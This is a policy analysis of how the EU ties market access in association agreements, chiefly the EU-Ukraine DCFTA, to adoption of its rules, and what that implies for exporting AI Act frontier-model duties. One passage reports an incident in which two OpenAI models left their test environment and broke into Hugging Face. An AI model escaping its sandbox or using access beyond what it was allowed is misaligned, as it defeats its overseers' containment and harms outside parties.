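# Making AI safety rules a condition of trade: evidence from EU association agreements

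## How the EU exchanges market access for adoption of its rules

An association agreement is a treaty that gives a country outside the European Union a lasting, privileged relationship with it, usually including free trade. The EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, signed the first with Greece in 1961 and the second with Turkey in 1963, and most of the EU's neighbours now have one. In many of these treaties, the partner state promises to rewrite parts of its law on the EU's model. In return, the EU opens parts of its market that an ordinary trade deal would leave closed, and often provides aid.

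The law in question is the acquis (in full, *acquis communautaire*), the whole body of EU law, including the founding treaties, thousands of legislative acts and the judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Most of the legislation consists of directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve by writing its own national law, a step called transposition. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state, without transposition.

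An EU regulation applies directly only in member states. A partner such as Moldova or Tunisia that has promised to follow one must pass a national act, just as it would for a directive. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein come closest to direct application because the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement requires them to take a regulation into national law without rewording it. Other partners usually have a looser duty, called approximation, to bring national law closer to EU law. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so a Ukrainian court can apply its rules only as far as the Ukrainian parliament has enacted them.

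### Six kinds of agreement

The EU does not ask every trading partner to adopt its rules. Its free trade agreements with South Korea and Japan, for instance, do not systematically transfer EU rules. *Differentiated European Integration of Ukraine in Comparative Perspective* (Duleba, 2021) compares agreements that do, looking at how much EU law the partner adopts, how closely it must copy that law, who checks compliance, and whether the partner has any part in drafting new rules. The table also includes the Mediterranean agreements, which Duleba left out. Its last row covers the three Deep and Comprehensive Free Trade Areas (DCFTAs), the trade parts of the association agreements that Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia signed in 2014.

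| Agreement | EU law the partner takes on | Access it gets | Say in making the rules | Membership in prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA (Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein) | Nearly all internal market law, but not agriculture, fisheries, taxation or trade policy | Free movement of goods, services, people and capital | Experts sit on the Commission's drafting committees without a vote; ministers attend EU meetings on Schengen, the border-free travel area | Not part of the agreement |
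| Swiss bilateral agreements (about 120) | All of it in air transport and Schengen, part of it in other sectors | Sector by sector | The Commission consults Swiss experts in some sectors; same Schengen rights as the EEA states | Not part of the agreements |
| Turkish customs union | Law on trade in goods, competition and intellectual property, plus the EU's external tariff | Industrial goods free of tariffs, no services | Experts sit on committees in the fields the union covers | Candidate, but the EU declared the talks frozen in 2018 |
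| Western Balkan agreements | Eventually all of it | Free trade in most goods; the full market comes with accession | No seat on the committees; some EU agencies and programmes | Yes |
| Mediterranean agreements (Morocco, Tunisia, Egypt and others) | Little that is fixed; approximation is a general aim of cooperation | Industrial goods free of tariffs, limits on many farm goods | No seat on the committees; some EU programmes | No |
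| DCFTAs (Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia) | Most trade and economic law, with looser approximation in other policies | Free trade in most goods; further opening depends on EU approval | No seat on the committees; some EU agencies and programmes | Not in the agreements, though all three states later became candidates |

Partners that adopt more EU law do not get more influence over it. Norwegian experts sit with the committees that help the Commission draft new acts, and Turkish experts do the same in a narrower field, but Ukrainian experts do not. Duleba concludes that the gap between how much EU law a partner must adopt and how much it helps shape that law is widest in Ukraine's agreement.

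Nobody disputes that Ukraine has no seat in the drafting of EU law, but the claim that it adopts more of that law than Norway is less certain. Commission negotiators told researchers that Ukraine would adopt about 95 percent of the EU's trade and economic law, and Duleba compares this with roughly 75 percent for Norway. But the Norwegian figure is a share of all EU legislation and counts law that Norway has actually adopted, while the Ukrainian figure covers only trade and economic law and counts what Ukraine has promised to adopt. Kataryna Wolczuk's *Ukraine and the EU* (2014), a brief for the European Policy Centre, put the Ukrainian share at 80 to 90 percent of trade law. The subjects covered are better evidence than either percentage, because Ukraine's agreement includes agriculture, fisheries and taxation, which the EEA leaves out.

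The agreements also differ in how closely a partner's law must match EU law. EEA law must be homogeneous with EU law, in both its rules and their interpretation. The Surveillance Authority of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), to which the three EEA states and Switzerland belong, can take an EEA state that falls short to the EFTA Court. In most sectors, Switzerland only has to keep its legislation equivalent, and both sides rely on good faith. The DCFTAs also aim at equivalence. Their main supervisor is a political body, an Association Council of ministers and EU representatives, backed by a dispute settlement process.

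The DCFTAs open parts of the EU market in stages, whereas the EEA states received the internal market as a whole. A DCFTA partner gets most of its tariff cuts under the treaty's timetable, but it has to earn certain further openings by enacting and applying the listed EU rules. The EU then assesses the result and, if the assessment is positive, opens the next part of the market. This arrangement, known as market access conditionality, is strictest for services and public procurement. The partner also has to keep up as EU law changes, and the Association Council can amend the annexes that list the rules.

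The partner country bears the costs long before it receives the benefits. Wolczuk gives the example of food safety, where Ukraine would have to build laboratories, set up inspections and train staff. Wolczuk also cites an estimate that companies bore about half the cost of legal harmonisation when the EU expanded eastward. The reward could look small by comparison. Ukraine was to apply EU standards to all its dairy production, including milk that would never leave the country, while the EU offered only low quotas for Ukrainian dairy exports. Wolczuk criticises the EU's negotiators for starting from what the single market could absorb, without estimating what the whole package would cost Ukraine.

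Wolczuk wrote that the agreement envisaged no membership "even in the long term", which was accurate in 2014. The EU then made Ukraine and Moldova candidate countries in June 2022 and Georgia in December 2023. So it offered only market access and aid for most of the past decade, and added the prospect of membership later. A reform that Ukraine passed in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what market access alone can achieve.

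### Rule export without a treaty

EU rules also spread without any agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules there. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company meets those rules everywhere, and it may then press its own government to adopt them so that local rivals face the same costs. In the scheme that Duleba borrows from the political scientists Sandra Lavenex and Frank Schimmelfennig, this is governance by market, because the rules spread through competitive pressure.

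An association agreement binds a state, which must legislate and supervise, and risks losing market access if it does neither. The Brussels effect instead depends on companies choosing to follow EU rules outside the EU, which they do only while it is cheaper to make one version of a product than two. A software company can easily make separate versions by delaying a European release or switching off a feature for European users, and a neighbouring country then gets whichever version the company chooses to supply.

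The EU relied on the Brussels effect to spread its AI rules. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, policymakers expected other countries to base their laws on the AI Act because the EU had a large market and legislated first. The institute doubts that this will happen. *Risk without borders* checks the Act against nine malicious uses of AI and finds that it covers one, state surveillance, extensively, but has almost no direct coverage of four others, including biological weapons. Other EU laws fill many such gaps within the EU, but a country that copies only the AI Act is left with them, and the institute thinks few countries will want to adopt the whole set of laws.

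The DCFTA partners are unusual in having promised to adopt much of the set of EU rules. The objection is therefore weaker against a treaty with Ukraine than against hopes that Brazil or India will imitate the EU. It still applies if a partner adopts only the parts it likes, a pattern known as selective adoption.

### The AI rules at issue

Most of the AI Act concerns uses of AI. It bans some, such as social scoring, and puts conditions on others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. All providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act places further obligations on providers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, which it classes as "general-purpose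 AI models with systemic risk".

A model can enter that category in two ways under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 such operations a second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would reach the threshold in 10^25 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Training runs rarely reach full speed, so a month is more realistic.

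That is no longer a large cluster, and the threshold will cover more and more models unless the Commission raises it. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Under *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the provider of such a model has four further duties:

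- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

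The article does not define a passing test result or set a deadline in days. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to define risk tiers in advance, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It also agrees to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Before release, it must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, and it must report any incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of its model, with some exceptions.

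The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Elcano analysts' finding that the systemic-risk duties cover biological weapons only incidentally therefore looks too harsh, at least for frontier models. A company may decline to sign, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way to meet Article 55. A country that copied the article without the Code would get four broad duties and little guidance on how to judge compliance.

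The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product such as a medical device. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Elcano's analysts had listed both kinds of content among the Act's gaps.

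The Omnibus left the frontier duties and the threshold unchanged, but it changed the standing of the Code. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this is because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. A harmonised European standard would create that presumption for the duties it covers.

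As of December 2026, the frontier duties are in force and enforceable. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

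It had reason to ask, because in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By then, the duty to report serious incidents had applied for nearly a year, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to comply.

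The EU AI Act applies to American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market includes offering it for download, through a cloud service or inside an application. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

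The EU's neighbours get only part of the benefit. Suppose a Californian company sells one model in both Paris and Chișinău. It must meet all four duties because it sells in Paris, and Moldovans benefit from any safeguards it builds into the model. But the risk assessment concerns risks to the EU, the incident reports go to Brussels, and the Act gives Moldova's government no right to see them or to order a correction. If the company sold a different model only in Chișinău, the Act would not apply to that model.

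## What the EU-Ukraine agreement demands and offers

A neighbouring state would need its own version of the EU's rules to get such powers. This section examines how the EU secures such laws through its agreement with Ukraine, because the EU largely used that agreement as the template for Moldova's and Georgia's. The two sides began provisionally applying the trade part on 1 January 2016, and the whole treaty entered into force on 1 September 2017. Petrov, Van der Loo and Van Elsuwege (2015), in *The EU-Ukraine Association Agreement*, put its length at about 2,140 pages of the EU's Official Journal, with 46 annexes. Most of the concrete duties are in the annexes.

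### From "endeavour" to dated lists

Ukraine had made a weaker promise in its 1994 partnership agreement with the EU. Under Article 51, it was to "endeavour to ensure" that its laws gradually became compatible with EU law. The article listed fields such as banking, customs and nuclear law, but it did not specify which EU acts Ukraine should copy and set no dates or penalties. Petrov and colleagues consider this hardly a formal legal commitment. The joint council that oversaw the partnership could only make recommendations.

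The newer treaty, whose text appears in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Association Agreement* (2013), replaced the earlier commitment to endeavour with a duty. Under Article 474, Ukraine "will carry out gradual approximation" to the EU law listed in Annexes I to XLIV, on the terms set in each annex. The word "gradual" still leaves room for delay, so the duty is stricter in some chapters than in others.

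The agreement is fairly strict about industrial goods. Article 56 obliges Ukraine to write the relevant EU acts into its law by the dates in Annex III and to set up the administration needed to apply them. Ukraine must also adopt European technical standards and withdraw conflicting ones, including the Soviet-era GOST standards. In the meantime, it may amend its laws in this field only to bring them closer to EU law. But if Ukraine misses a date in Annex III, the article merely requires it to "indicate a new timetable".

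The Association Council updates the annexes under Article 463 by agreement between the two sides, so a new EU act does not bind Ukraine until Ukraine's government has accepted it. *The EU-Ukraine Association Agreement and DCFTA* (Van der Loo, 2022) lists updates to Ukraine's annexes on food safety, services, procurement and energy between 2018 and 2021. The parties can also relax the terms. They can extend a timetable or change the list of EU acts whenever both agree (Emerson and Movchan, *Deepening EU-Ukrainian Relations*).

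### Monitoring and the decision to open the market

Article 475 sets out how Ukraine's progress is to lead to market access:

1. Ukraine reports to the EU on its progress, where appropriate before the deadline for the act in question.
2. The EU assesses whether Ukrainian law matches EU law and whether Ukraine implements and enforces it. It can do this alone or, by agreement, jointly with Ukraine, and the monitoring may include on-the-spot missions with EU agencies, independent experts or non-governmental bodies.
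3. The treaty's joint bodies discuss the findings and may send the Association Council a recommendation, which needs unanimity.
4. If both sides agree that Ukraine has implemented the necessary trade measures and is enforcing them, the Association Council "shall agree on further market opening".

Petrov and colleagues regard the on-the-spot missions as a new and far-reaching instrument, meant to ensure that Ukraine does more than change the wording of its laws. That is a fair reading of the purpose, but the article only permits missions, without setting a minimum number or giving inspectors a specific right to enter a site or see a document. Article 472 also lets each side withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This would rarely matter in a dairy inspection, but it could matter a great deal if the EU wanted to see how a neighbour's government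 had tested an AI model for cyber offence.

The word "shall" in the last step is weaker than it looks, because the duty arises only once the EU has agreed that Ukraine is ready. Under the article's final paragraph, Ukraine cannot use dispute settlement to challenge a failure to decide. It could therefore work on reforms for years, meet what it believed to be every requirement, and have no tribunal to turn to if the EU disagreed. The EU has good reason to insist on this, because it does not want arbitrators to open its market to products it considers unsafe.

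Other disagreements about the trade part of the treaty can go to arbitration. If a case depends on the meaning of an EU act listed in the annexes, Article 322 provides for a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Disputes about the rest of the treaty go to the Association Council, which can settle them with a binding decision only if both sides agree to it.

### Breaches of common values

Petrov and colleagues distinguish market access conditionality, which offers Ukraine something new, from what they call common values conditionality, which lets either side withdraw existing benefits if the other violates certain basic principles.

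Article 2 defines the "essential elements" of the agreement, which include democracy, human rights, the rule of law, respect for sovereignty and borders, and efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Article 3 adds further aims, such as a market economy, good governance and the fight against corruption. The parties describe these aims as central to their relationship, but a breach of Article 3 alone does not allow either side to suspend the trade part of the agreement.

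Article 478 sets out the penalties. If one side believes the other has broken an ordinary obligation, it must formally request a settlement and wait three months before taking "appropriate measures". It must prefer the measures that least disturb the agreement, and it may not suspend any rights under the trade part. The three-month wait and the ban on suspending trade rights do not apply only if the other side has violated an essential element or has denounced the agreement in a way that international law does not allow.

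So if Ukraine fails to adopt an environmental directive, the EU cannot use Article 478 to restore tariffs. The trade part does contain some narrower penalties. Article 37, for example, allows either side to suspend preferences on a product for renewable six-month periods if the other repeatedly fails to help investigate customs fraud. Mostly, though, a government that does not adopt a listed law risks only missing out on further market access.

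An AI safety duty could be included as one more listed act, with a weak penalty behind it, or as an essential element. Breaching an essential element carries the strongest penalty in the treaty, but that penalty was designed for grave violations and would be awkward to use over a late incident report. The EU has made a security obligation an essential element before, in the clause on weapons of mass destruction. Under Article 11, however, that clause relies on existing disarmament and non-proliferation treaties, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

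### Which chapters offer further access

Van der Loo finds market access conditionality in only four areas of the trade part. In two of them, the decision falls to the Association Committee in its trade configuration, a meeting of senior officials known as the Trade Committee.

| Area | What Ukraine must adopt | What the EU can open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products (Articles 56–57, Annex III) | EU technical rules and standards, with the bodies that test products and police the market | Trade in the covered goods on the same terms as between member states | Both sides, by adding a protocol after an EU check |
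| Food, animals and plants (Articles 64–66, Annex V) | EU law on food safety, animal health, plant health and animal welfare | Fewer border checks, simpler certificates and easier listing of approved producers | The importing side alone |
| Services (Articles 114, 124 and 133, Annex XVII) | EU law on post, telecoms, finance and maritime transport | "Internal market treatment", the same freedom to set up and sell services that EU companies have | Trade Committee |
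| Public procurement (Articles 148–154, Annex XXI) | EU procurement law, in five phases | The right to bid for more kinds of public contract on equal terms | Trade Committee |

Ukraine has the best procedural protection in food safety. Once monitoring finds that Ukrainian law matches EU law, Article 66 treats that finding as a request for recognition, so Ukraine does not have to apply. The decision is the EU's alone, but the EU must open consultations within three months and normally decide within 360 days of receiving a full dossier. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing and state the conditions for another attempt.

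For financial services, Article 145 also requires Ukraine to free its capital movements to the same degree as the EU, and the EU side must be satisfied with both the wording and the enforcement of those rules. A bank in Kyiv could therefore be shut out of the EU market because of a currency restriction unrelated to banking supervision.

Elsewhere in the trade part, Ukraine takes on obligations but gains no further market access by meeting them. This applies to customs, competition, intellectual property and energy, and to the chapter on labour and the environment, where Article 290 requires Ukraine to approximate its laws and administrative practice to the acquis. Outside the trade part, a title on economic cooperation covers subjects such as consumer protection, company law and employment. Ukraine promised to adopt EU directives there too, but Article 475 limits market opening to what the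 trade part provides. A frontier AI duty placed among the cooperation chapters would therefore bind Ukraine without giving it further market access.

The original tariff cuts, scheduled in Annex I-A, were not conditional on approximation either. Emerson and Movchan recount that the EU eliminated 94.7 percent of its tariffs in April 2014, before Ukraine had signed the trade chapters. By the time Ukraine's deadlines for adopting EU law began to run, it already had much of what an exporter would want from a free trade agreement. The rewards the EU could still offer for reform were worth less, at least in the short run.

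### How Ukraine obtained access in mobile roaming

Mobile roaming is a small part of the telecoms sector, but it shows the whole procedure, from listing EU acts to opening the market. EU residents can use their phones in other member states without surcharges, and Ukraine wanted to join this arrangement. Article 124 already obliged Ukraine to align its telecoms law with the EU acts listed in Appendix XVII-3, and Article 4 of Annex XVII provides for internal market treatment in return.

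The Trade Committee began by adding the EU's roaming laws to the list in the appendix in 2023. These included a regulation from April 2022, so a law that the EU passed eight years after signing the treaty became part of the exchange. The parties would have to make a similar change to bring in the AI Act.

On 7 November 2024, Ukraine notified the EU that it had met the conditions and asked for a full assessment. The result was mixed, judging by the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). Ukraine had enacted EU regulations with wording that differed in places from the originals. It needed more time for three provisions of the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms directive, and its timetable for the whole directive had ended on 31 December 2024.

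The Commission proposed amending the appendix rather than waiting for Ukraine to finish. The amendment removed provisions unrelated to roaming from the assessment, gave Ukraine extra time for the other three and set a new timetable for the directive. It also gave the EU text priority wherever the Ukrainian version differed. The Commission cited the war, which had disrupted Ukraine's lawmaking, and argued that the delay would not undermine the purpose of opening the market. According to *Ukraine joining the EU roaming area*, published by the Ukrainian telecoms regulator NKEK, the parties changed the appendix to avoid postponing the decision on access.

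Two of the three delayed provisions, Articles 7(2) and 8(1), are among the directive's rules on the dismissal of a regulator's leaders and its political independence. The EU was therefore willing to open the market before Ukraine had fully implemented rules that protect its regulator from the government. This is probably harmless for phone charges, which customers can check on their bills. The same concession would be much riskier for frontier AI, because the public has to rely on a regulator to read confidential test results.

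On 16 July 2025, the EU-Ukraine Association Committee (2025) granted internal market treatment for roaming in its Decision No 2/2025, a little over eight months after Ukraine's notification. From 1 January 2026, Ukrainians could call, text and use mobile data in all 27 member states at no extra cost, according to EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes the Council's decision to integrate Ukraine*. The trade part of the agreement had begun to apply exactly ten years earlier. The practical gain was limited because Ukrainian and EU operators already had a voluntary agreement, which the decision put on a legal footing.

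Roaming is also only a small part of what the services chapter offers. To gain internal market treatment in telecoms as a whole, Ukraine must still transpose the full directive. In October 2022, Van der Loo recorded that the parties had still not considered internal market treatment in any of the four service sectors.

Public procurement also moved slowly, although the treaty prescribes a tighter sequence. Article 151 gave both sides six months, until mid-2016, to meet basic standards, such as advertising contracts and allowing bidders to challenge an award before an impartial body. Ukraine also had to submit a roadmap, which the Trade Committee endorsed in 2018. After each of the five phases, the committee must assess the quality of Ukraine's legislation and how it is implemented in practice, and it may not evaluate a phase until it has approved the one before. According to Van der Loo,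 phase 1 was almost complete in October 2022. The EU-Ukraine Association Committee (2023) approved phases 1 and 2 on 30 November 2023.

Industrial goods had not reached even that point by the autumn of 2025. *Why the EU-Ukraine DCFTA review matters* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, expected an agreement on product certification by the end of that year, but the Commission's action plan for 2025 and 2026 still referred to starting negotiations.

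### The tariff review of October 2025

The EU has since attached conditions to tariffs as well. Article 29 allows either side, five years after the agreement takes effect, to request talks on faster or wider tariff cuts. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) records that Ukraine's request led to talks in 2021, which stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion. From June 2022 to June 2025, the EU suspended its remaining duties and quotas on Ukrainian goods. Ukraine's farm exports surged, and according to CEPS, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia responded with national import bans. The EU let the suspension expire and resumed the talks.

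The Trade Committee adopted the result on 14 October 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. Industrial goods were already free of duty, so the changes concern food and farm products. Many of these come under tariff quotas, which let in a fixed volume duty-free and apply the normal duty to anything above it. European Pravda's *How trade rules with EU have changed* (2025), drawing on an analysis by the Ukrainian economist Veronika Movchan, reports that the number of quotas fell from 36 to 31. The parties abolished four, merged another four into two and created one for flour.

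Most of the remaining quotas are larger. The sugar quota is five times its old size and the honey quota almost six times, and overall Ukraine can sell about 35 percent more under quotas than the 2014 terms allowed. Yogurt and kefir no longer face any tariff, which addresses part of Wolczuk's 2014 complaint about the meagre offer on dairy. The lamb quota did not change, but Ukraine cannot use it because its lamb has not cleared the EU's food safety restrictions.

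In return, Ukraine has to adopt EU production standards on animal welfare, feed, veterinary medicines, pesticides, water pollution, industrial emissions and genetically modified organisms. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Ukraine must align its legislation with a list of EU acts by 31 December 2028, and it reports on its progress every year. If the Commission cannot conclude that Ukraine has aligned its legislation, the EU may suspend some or all of the new preferences for the products concerned after 30 days' notice. Ukraine can then submit new information and request a review, which may take no longer than four weeks. If the review finds in Ukraine's favour, the EU must restore the preferences within two months.

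This reverses the order of Article 475, under which Ukraine reforms first and the EU then opens its market if it agrees that the reforms are sufficient. Under the 2025 terms, Ukraine received the larger quotas more than three years before its deadline, and the EU can take them back without Ukraine's consent. These terms are easier on the partner, which can earn money from exports while it pays for reform. They also give the EU a penalty that is easier to use than Article 478's, because suspension affects particular products and leaves the rest of the agreement in place.

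The new condition is weaker than Article 475 in one respect. It requires Ukraine to "align its legislation", whereas Article 475 also requires Ukraine to enforce the measures. Ukraine could meet the new condition by passing every listed law by December 2028, even if few farms had changed how they keep their hens.

The sums at stake are also modest. Movchan's institute and the German Economic Team expect Ukraine's exports to the EU to fall by about $1.1 billion compared with 2024, despite the larger quotas, with the steepest drop in wheat. CEPS puts the loss at a similar $1.2 billion, or 2.9 percent of Ukraine's total exports. This loss comes from the end of the wartime scheme, so Ukraine bears it whether or not it adopts the standards. If Ukraine misses the deadline, the worst outcome under the clause is a return to the 2014 terms. Its incentive to comply is therefore the difference between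 the 2014 and 2025 quotas, plus whatever it hopes to gain from later talks.

Those hopes may go largely unmet. When it announced the deal, the Council said that access for sugar, poultry, eggs, wheat, maize and honey would remain limited, according to EEAS's *EU-Ukraine trade*. These products matter most to Ukrainian farmers and worry EU farmers most. Full compliance would make further liberalisation possible but would not entitle Ukraine to it.

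Compliance would not fully protect Ukraine's existing trade access either. The review added a safeguard clause, which either side can use if imports under the new preferences cause or threaten "serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties", even in a single member state. European Pravda's *Ukraine and EU approve updated trade terms* (2025) reported that Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Taras Kachka, called the new terms "open-ended". They have no expiry date, but the EU now has two separate grounds for cutting them back.

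### The ban on wood exports

Article 35, one of the agreement's clearest provisions, forbids either side to ban exports to the other. In 2015, the year after it signed, Ukraine banned the export of all unprocessed wood for ten years. The EU protested from the start and requested an arbitration panel in 2020. That December, the panel found the ban incompatible with Article 35. On a web page that also covers the October 2025 review, the European Commission still says it is encouraging Ukraine to comply.

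To meet this obligation, Ukraine only had to repeal a ban, which required no laboratories, inspectors or new agency. If a plain prohibition and a ruling against Ukraine were not enough to settle the matter in nearly five years, the treaty's wording is poor evidence that Ukraine applies the far more demanding rules on food safety or procurement. Showing that it does requires evidence from outside the treaty, such as inspection records and compliance scores.

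In the roaming case, by contrast, Ukraine changed its law and the EU opened its market, as Annex XVII provides. But this does not prove that the offer of access caused the reform, because Ukraine was already in accession talks and would have needed EU telecoms law for membership anyway.

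## Theory and experiments on when a conditional offer changes a state's rules

It is hard to tell which motive lay behind Ukraine's telecoms reform. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier faced the same problem on a larger scale in *Governance by conditionality* (2004), where they proposed the external incentives model to explain why the countries of central and eastern Europe adopted so much EU law before joining.

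### The external incentives model

In this model the EU chooses some rules and a reward, and a government weighs the reward against the trouble of adopting the rules. If the government declines, the EU normally keeps the reward and adds no further punishment. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe the condition in words, but it is easier to work with as an inequality. The government adopts the rules if

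(p − q) × d × R > C

where

- R is the value of the reward to the government;
- d is a discount for delay, close to 1 if the EU will pay soon and close to 0 if payment is many years away;
- p is the government's estimate of the chance that the EU will pay if it meets the conditions;
- q is its estimate of the chance that the EU will pay even if it does not;
- C is the cost of adoption at home.

The offer's credibility is the gap between p and q. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017), a later restatement, divides credibility into a promise to deliver the reward (a high p) and a threat to withhold it (a low q). A government has equally little reason to reform whether it expects to get access regardless of what it does or expects never to get it.

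It is hard to keep both the promise and the threat credible. If the EU barely needs a partner, it can easily turn the partner away, but for the same reason the partner may doubt that the EU will ever deliver what it promised. Once the EU has spent years preparing the partner, its promise looks more credible but its threat to refuse looks less so. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro write in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that research on coercion has concentrated on threats and neglected the assurance that a state which complies will be left alone. The safeguard clause in Ukraine's 2025 tariff terms weakens that kind of assurance.

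Clarity also affects p. A government that cannot tell which reforms will satisfy the EU may pass the wrong ones, or wait. Precise conditions, regular feedback and a plain signal about which conditions the EU will insist on all help. A duty to keep an AI model "adequately" secure, without further detail, would give a government little guidance on which reforms to pass.

The cost C has several sources. A government may fear losing votes or a coalition partner, or it may lack the money or expert staff to apply a rule it is willing to pass. C also rises with the number of veto players the rule hurts. Veto players are domestic actors who can block a change of rules, such as a coalition party or a second chamber of parliament.

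Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier first assumed that adopting EU rules always has some domestic downside for a government, since it would otherwise have adopted them already. They later dropped this assumption because some governments want a reform and use the EU's demand to overcome opponents at home. When that happens, the reform is poor evidence that the reward had to be large.

### A worked example with ten rules

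The inequality implies that a government may adopt only some of the rules even when it acts in good faith. Suppose the EU asks a hypothetical state to adopt ten rules. The least costly rule costs the government 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Access to the EU market is worth 80. The government sees a 75 percent chance that the EU will reward compliance with access and expects nothing otherwise, so the expected reward is 0.75 × 80 = 60. This example ignores delay.

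The state's response depends on how the EU hands out the reward. In the last row of the table, passing a law makes up a fifth of each rule's cost, and enforcing it makes up the rest.

| What the EU pays for | What the state adopts | Cost | Expected reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rules, enforced | All ten | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Each rule separately, a tenth of the reward apiece | The five cheapest | 15 | 30 | 15 |
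| Any seven rules, enforced | The seven cheapest | 28 | 60 | 32 |
| All ten rules, with no check on enforcement | Ten laws, none enforced | 11 | 60 | 49 |

Only the first offer gets the EU everything it wants, and the government barely accepts it. If the government's confidence in the EU fell from 75 to 50 percent, the expected reward would drop to 40, and the state would reject the demand for all ten rules but still adopt seven under the more lenient offer. The EU can therefore secure more rules with a lenient offer when its promises are in doubt, which is one defence of its decision to postpone parts of the telecoms directive and open roaming anyway. The drawback is that the next applicant will expect the same leniency.

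Once the state has its access under the third offer, adopting the last three rules would cost another 8 + 9 + 10 = 27 and bring no further benefit, so it stops. The EU could change this by threatening to close the market again. Access is worth 80, so the government would adopt those rules only if it put the chance of losing access at more than 27/80, or about 34 percent. *A model of Europeanisation with and without convergence*, a short formal paper, similarly concludes that tolerance of non-compliance matters as much as the severity of the punishment. A government that had watched the EU's response to Ukraine's wood export ban would probably put the chance well below 34 percent.

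The example doesn't show which rules matter most, and there is no reason to assume they are the cheap ones. In AI law, copying a definition costs very little, while hiring people who can test a frontier model costs a great deal.

### Other reasons to adopt EU rules

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compare their model with two alternatives. In the social learning account, a government adopts EU rules because it accepts the EU's authority and comes to think the rules are right. In the lesson-drawing account, it copies a rule because its own policy has failed and the EU's seems to work. Other researchers put more weight on networks, in which officials and regulators work with their EU counterparts on committees and in agencies, and then adopt EU practices at home.

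These accounts differ first on the timing of reforms. If governments are responding to incentives, reforms should cluster between the offer and the EU's decision, then tail off. A government that is drawing lessons may start before any offer, and one that has been persuaded should continue after it has received the reward.

The explanations also differ on which rules a state leaves out. Under the incentives model, gaps should appear where adoption is expensive. Under social learning, they should appear where a rule lacks legitimacy, for example because the EU's own members ignore it or because it has no basis in wider international norms. A lesson-drawing government skips rules that solve none of its problems and rewrites others to suit local conditions. If networks matter most, a country's telecoms regulator and environment ministry could have very different adoption records, depending on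 how closely each works with the EU.

Evidence from before the eastern enlargement mostly supports incentives as the explanation for why states adopted EU rules. The case studies behind *Governance by conditionality*, which covered many policy areas and countries, found that the transfer of rules varied with the credibility of the EU's offer and the domestic cost of adoption. Learning and lesson-drawing mattered mainly where the EU had not offered membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier write that adoption was limited and selective before the EU made that offer. This is discouraging for association agreements that do not promise membership.

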